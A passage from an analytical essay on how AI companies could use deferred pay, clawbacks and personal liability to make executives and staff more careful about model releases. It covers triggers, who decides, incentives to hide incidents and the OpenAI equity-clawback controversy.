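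The remaining shares can be sold in stages over about a year. This restriction, called a lock-up, keeps insiders from selling too many shares at once after an offering. Like deferred pay, it makes holders wait, but they don't forfeit anything. After the lock-up ends, an employee can sell vested shares and leave long before anyone discovers a fault in a model.

### What the clawback law misses

Rule 10D-1 requires any company listed on an American exchange to have a clawback policy, and SpaceX said it would adopt one. But the rule covers only pay tied to financial results or the share price, and applies only after an error in the accounts, so it would not require executives to repay anything if a SpaceX model helped somebody shut down a power grid.

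Even after a false profit report, the executives would keep much of their equity. The rule doesn't cover Shotwell's recent options, because they vest with time. It presumably covers Musk's awards, which depend on market value. The Amodeis' new units depend on their staying and on the company going public. Neither condition is a financial result, so the rule probably doesn't cover those units.

The rule is also limited to executive officers. The Amodeis are the only cofounders Anthropic counts as executive officers, according to Gerut, although the other five hold titles such as chief science officer and chief compute officer. People in those jobs may have as much influence over a release as anyone in the company, but a clawback policy that followed the legal minimum could exclude them.

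A board can go further than the law requires. SpaceX's new share plan subjects awards to any clawback policy the company adopts, which could include one for AI harm. But the plan also requires an employee's consent to any change that reduces their rights under an existing award. A board that added an AI trigger after granting an award might have to argue in court about which clause prevails. Writing the trigger into each award from the start would be much safer.

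### Which people the rule should cover

At an AI company, the equivalent of a bank's material risk-takers would be anyone who can approve a release, waive a failed test or decide which safeguards to switch on. The definition should depend on what people do rather than on their job titles, because a company could get around a list of titles by moving the decision to someone not on it.

Most researchers have no say over a release and should be exempt from the rule. Safety testers are a harder case, because docking their pay whenever a model they had approved caused harm would give them a reason to fail every model, and a launch bonus would do the opposite. A salary with no launch bonus avoids both problems, and the company could still penalise a tester who falsified a result.

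Senior researchers seem to be good candidates for moderate deferral. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp predict that moderate deferral reliably increases care when other employers' offers determine the total value of someone's pay, and leading AI researchers can usually get such offers. The prediction is weaker if every large developer has to follow the same rule, because the competing offers then lose value too. An overly strict rule could also push researchers towards any start-up or foreign laboratory that is exempt.

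Developers might raise pay to compensate for the added risk, as British banks seem to have done when deferral periods lengthened. The effect depends on the form of the raise. Suppose a research director has $4 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 2 percent chance of losing them under a new AI trigger. The expected loss is $80,000. If the company adds $80,000 to the director's salary, the director gets it whether or not the release goes badly, and still risks losing the $4 million. If the company instead adds a bonus for launching on time, it restores the incentive to hurry.

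### How much pay to hold, and for how long

AI companies already defer a larger share of their leaders' pay than the bank rules require, so a similar minimum would change very little for those leaders. A rule's effect on them would depend on how much of that pay the company can still cancel when the harm comes to light.

That amount shrinks quickly when the award vests in instalments. Suppose an employee receives an award on the day a model is released, and a fifth of the harms still hidden come to light each year, as in the earlier example of legal time limits. The next table gives the average share of the award that the company could still cancel when a harm surfaces, counting zero for harms that surface after the last payment.

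| How the award vests | Average share left to cancel |
| --- | --- |
| Equal quarterly parts over four years | 36% |
| All at once after four years | 59% |
| All at once after six years | 74% |

The four-year awards finish vesting on the same date, but the one that vests all at once puts far more of the money at risk. It would also be worth less to an employee who wants to buy a house next year. As a compromise, the company could let the shares vest every quarter but bar the employee from selling some of them for a few years, keeping the right to cancel the unsold ones if a trigger occurs.

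The waiting period should also start at the release. Under the British rules it starts at the award, which works when a bonus rewards that year's decisions. But an AI executive might receive a large grant in 2027 and approve a dangerous model in 2031, when almost all of the grant has vested. Requiring developers to hold back some shares for four years after each release would avoid this. A developer that released three models a year would always be holding back shares for its last twelve models.

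A rule limited to new awards would have little effect on founders. To put even 5 percent of an Anthropic founder's shares at risk, the company would have to place nearly $1 billion worth in escrow, and the founder would have to agree because he or she already owns the shares. There is a precedent for such an agreement. Musk had received about 25 million shares when xAI reached a valuation target. In March 2026, SpaceX cancelled them, along with the rest of that award, and granted him restricted shares that have yet to vest. However, the new conditions were about growth, and the potential reward was enormous.

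Founders lose money if harm damages the company. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost each cofounder about $1.9 billion at the offer price, far more than any clawback of recent awards. But the price will fall only if investors expect the company to pay for the harm or lose customers over it. Company liability therefore probably gives founders a stronger reason to prevent harm than a pay rule could. Even that incentive has limits, since the bank chief executives who held huge stakes in 2006 were not careful enough to protect those stakes.

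### Which failures would cost someone their pay

The British grounds for clawback would be fairly easy to adapt to AI companies. A company could penalise someone for releasing a model that had failed a required test, or for leaving a known danger out of a published safety report. It could act on either before anyone was hurt. It would also spare someone who had made a careful decision but been unlucky, as Tanaka and Thanassoulis recommend.

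These grounds don't cover an employee who follows every procedure but sincerely trusts the model too much. A trigger modelled on the American restatement rule might cover that employee. Suppose a developer forecasts before release that a model will misbehave in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate is 1 in 10,000. The developer would have to correct its forecast publicly, and the people who approved the release would lose part of the award tied to it, even if they had been honest.

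Staff could protect themselves by always forecasting 1 in 1,000, so the developer would also have to discourage pessimism, for example by delaying or restricting any release with a high forecast. Like the scoring of forecasts, this trigger would work only for frequent failures. For a catastrophe, the developer would instead have to judge staff by whether they had followed a sound process.

A short list of clawback triggers would lead AI companies to concentrate on the listed items, as companies did with accounting under Rule 10D-1. A general ground such as "serious failure of risk management" covers more but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

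### Who would decide

Boards are a poor choice to decide alone whether to claw back pay, because they have rarely used the clawback policies they already had. Boards at AI companies with powerful founders may be even more reluctant. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so its pay committee can include directors who aren't independent. Musk has historically been mainly responsible for the other executives' pay, and the new committee will consult him about everyone's pay except his own.

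Anthropic is also a controlled company, but its unusual structure might help. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Directors elected by the trust would find it easier to take away a founder's pay than directors chosen by that founder would, but nobody knows yet whether they would do it.

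It might be better to divide the decision. An outside body, such as a regulator or the auditor that certifies the developer, would decide whether a trigger had occurred. If one had, the board would have to recover the money, with as little discretion as Rule 10D-1 allows. The outside body would need access to the developer's logs, and it could not depend on the developer for its fees.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

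In May 2024, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security goals. In 2023, hackers linked to China had read American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board later concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

Before the new link took effect, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year that ended in June 2024, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mainly because of share awards. The cut was about 7 percent of that total, and he had requested it himself, so it is weak evidence of what a board would do to an unwilling executive. A target for progress also differs from a clawback because it rewards leaders for completing planned work, and they keep the money if a flaw in that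 work appears five years later.

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees shows the risk of letting a company control when clawback applies. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he apologised for the clause. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

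The threat mattered even though OpenAI never carried it out. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Few people could be expected to do the same, and those who signed could not warn the public about a dangerous release. Clawback meant to make insiders more careful can therefore also keep them quiet, especially when a private company decides when to use it and keeps what it recovers.

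A pay rule for AI companies should therefore list every permitted ground for taking equity and cancel any contract that adds others. Criticism of the company and reports to a regulator could never be grounds. Forfeited shares could go to a fund for victims, so the company would gain nothing by inventing a reason to take them.

### Reasons to hide an incident

Even a fair trigger gives people a reason to hide what would set it off. Suppose a manager with $3 million in unvested shares discovers that a model has been leaking customers' data. Reporting the leak carries a 40 percent chance of losing the shares. If the manager keeps quiet, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else finds out, in which case the manager is certain to lose them. The expected loss from reporting is therefore $1.2 million, twice the $0.6 million from keeping quiet.

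Doubling the amount at stake strengthens the manager's incentive to stay silent, because it also doubles the gap in expected loss between reporting and silence. The company has to make reporting less costly or discovery more likely instead. If prompt reporters never lost more than a tenth of their shares, the manager would lose at most $300,000 by reporting. Silence would also become the worse choice if the chance of discovery rose above 40 percent. Automatic logs help raise that chance, as they did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but they help less if the manager who wants to hide the leak also decides what to log.

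If people who report a problem face a smaller penalty, an executive could push through a risky release, confess as soon as it failed, and lose very little. The smaller penalty should therefore not be available to anyone who knew about the danger before the release. People who had no part in the decision should lose nothing for reporting it, and they need a way to reach someone outside the company whose own pay is not at risk.

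Staff can also hide an incident by classifying it as minor, as companies may have done with accounting errors. An AI developer should therefore not let staff rate an incident's severity if their pay depends on the rating.

### Damages and prison for executives

Some proposals go beyond pay. Tsetis, who cofounded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants AI leaders held personally responsible if they release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Several AI companies promised independent audits and board oversight of safety in an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, but he objects that the accord is voluntary.

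His main argument, drawn from his own experience, is that personal exposure makes a company's leaders worry about what a testing checklist leaves out. He also says it made him insist on hearing about problems early. This second claim is harder to accept for AI companies, because a leader's exposure could equally make subordinates afraid to report bad news, and one founder's recollection isn't enough evidence to show which effect is stronger.

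The New England bank presidents are better evidence that personal liability makes people careful, but they were liable regardless of what they knew. Tsetis would mostly punish knowing misconduct, which gives executives some reason to avoid finding out about dangers. He would also punish underfunding safety teams, which would reduce that incentive if a court could decide how much funding was enough.

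Few of the other 2026 proposals are clearly directed at executives. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Graham reports that the Hawley–Murphy bill would also impose criminal liability. Such liability does not necessarily fall on executives, because a court can convict and fine a company without any of them losing money.

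Developers could face up to 20 years in prison under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). Because the bill bans the technology itself, its penalties would apply even if no harm had occurred. It would not penalize the overconfident release of a system that remained legal.

One advantage of prison over any financial penalty is that a $19 billion fortune does not make it easier to bear. But the objections are serious. Many people contribute to a release, and prosecutors might charge the most visible one. Executives might withhold useful systems to protect themselves, and capable people might refuse the jobs with the most responsibility for safety. Criminal courts also require much stronger proof than civil ones, so convictions would probably be rare.

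The case for personal penalties is strongest when an executive hides a known danger. Concealment is easier to prove than bad judgement about a new technology, and punishing it does not discourage anyone from taking a reasonable risk openly. Such penalties would also give the manager with the leaking model, who now has only shares to lose, more reason to speak up.
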